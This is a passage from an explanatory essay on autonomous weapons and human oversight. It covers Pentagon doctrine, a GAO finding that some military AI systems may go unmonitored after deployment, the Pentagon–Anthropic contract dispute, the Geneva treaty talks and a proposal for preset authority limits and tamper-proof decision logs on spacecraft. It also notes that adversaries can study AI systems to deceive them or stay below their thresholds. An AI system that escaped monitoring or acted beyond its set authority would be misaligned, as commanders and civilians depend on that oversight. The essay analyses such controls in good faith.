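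A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine if the official meant today's systems and the doctrine describes later ones. In September the Pentagon began planning a separate command for autonomous warfare, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

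The people who build these systems may not always follow the existing guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A person can't correct a system that nobody is monitoring, even when the communication delay is short. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

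### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over the terms of its contract. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the measures against the company unprecedented.

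Much of the quarrel was about whether a supplier or the government may set limits. The government's position has some merit, since elected officials and military commanders answer to the public in a way that a company doesn't. But "any lawful use" doesn't address reliability. A lawful use can still be a bad idea if the model makes mistakes under pressure from an enemy. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, could imagine AI deciding what to hit, but only once people were confident that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

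The Pentagon could answer that its own tests should establish this, and Directive 3000.09 requires those tests whatever a contract allows. Even after testing, a missile could use the most capable language models only over a communications link, because they run in data centres.

The June memorandum also forbids arrangements that let a company disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a ban on pulling the plug. As with forged cancel orders, the government wants only its own chain of command to be able to stop a weapon.

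### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the review conference of November 2026, but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

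The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Human Rights Watch called the outcome "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

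The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It also pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough.

Under the ICRC's scheme, a missile that hunts warships would probably be a restricted weapon, since it targets a ship and not a person, even though it could kill the crew. It would be banned if its effects were unpredictable, which depends on the enemy it is assumed to face. KataGo, for example, was dependable until an opponent studied it. A treaty that requires predictability will have to specify whether a weapon must remain predictable while an enemy is trying to deceive it. The American directive already requires tests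 against such an enemy, but it applies only to American forces.

States that want fewer limits have serious reasons. The law of war already applies to these weapons, with or without a new treaty. The White House memorandum claims that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and that rivals are using autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. A state that accepted strict limits could then lose to one that didn't. A link may also fail just when a weapon needs it, and a country under attack by hundreds of missiles may not have enough people to approve each shot.

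Critics reply that precision doesn't help when the weapon has chosen the wrong ship. They also argue that fear of rivals, which discourages each state from limiting itself alone, is the usual reason for having a treaty. But such a treaty would be hard to check, because a missile that needs permission to attack and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which could be changed after an inspection.

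Besides opposing binding rules, Russia raised procedural objections that led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former officers now want states to be ready for a process outside the consensus forum. Such a process would probably produce a stronger text, but the text would bind only the states that joined.

Being at war doesn't by itself seem to decide a country's position. Ukraine, which has more reason than most countries to want drones that keep working when jammed, was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* ("Russia blocked an agreement on limiting autonomous weapons during UN talks", 2026).

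### Authority set in advance for spacecraft

Oktenli's article in The Space Review proposes setting the limits of a spacecraft's authority before it loses its link. The US Space Force would define in its doctrine the thresholds beyond which a satellite may act alone, and who is responsible if it acts wrongly. Designers would build those limits into the hardware and software from the start, because adding them to a billion-dollar system later might fail. Under what Oktenli calls "deferred accountability", the satellite would record every decision it made alone in a log that nobody could secretly alter, and the chain of command would examine the log when the link returned.

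By his account, the Space Force's basic doctrine of April 2025 defines orbital and electromagnetic warfare but leaves out who may authorise a machine to act. Directive 3000.09 fills only part of this gap. It covers armed spacecraft but not unarmed ones, so it does not apply when an unarmed satellite autonomously approaches or dodges another, even if the other side takes the move for an attack. It also exempts non-lethal autonomous jamming of equipment from the senior review.

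The audit would work well for a satellite that survives. A missile destroys itself, so it would have to transmit its record before impact, and a jammer could block the last and most informative part. Even a complete record showing that the missile mistook a freighter for a warship would only help with fixing the software and assigning blame after the freighter was lost. Oktenli's thresholds are therefore more important than his audit. They also need revision, because an enemy who works out what they are can stay just below them or provoke a satellite into crossing them.

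Interceptors in orbit raise the same problem more urgently. Golden Dome is to include such interceptors, and if its commanders automate more as an attack speeds up, as General Guetlein has suggested, the main human decision might be to change the level of automation. The pressure comes from the number of missiles and the few minutes available to stop them, and light delay has little to do with it in low orbit.

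An interceptor that hits a warhead kills nobody, so the legal case for requiring a person's approval is weaker than it is for an attack on a ship. Preventing escalation is a stronger reason to keep a person in control. If the software mistook a rocket carrying astronauts for a missile and shot it down, the astronauts would die, and the country that launched the rocket might see the interception as the start of a war.
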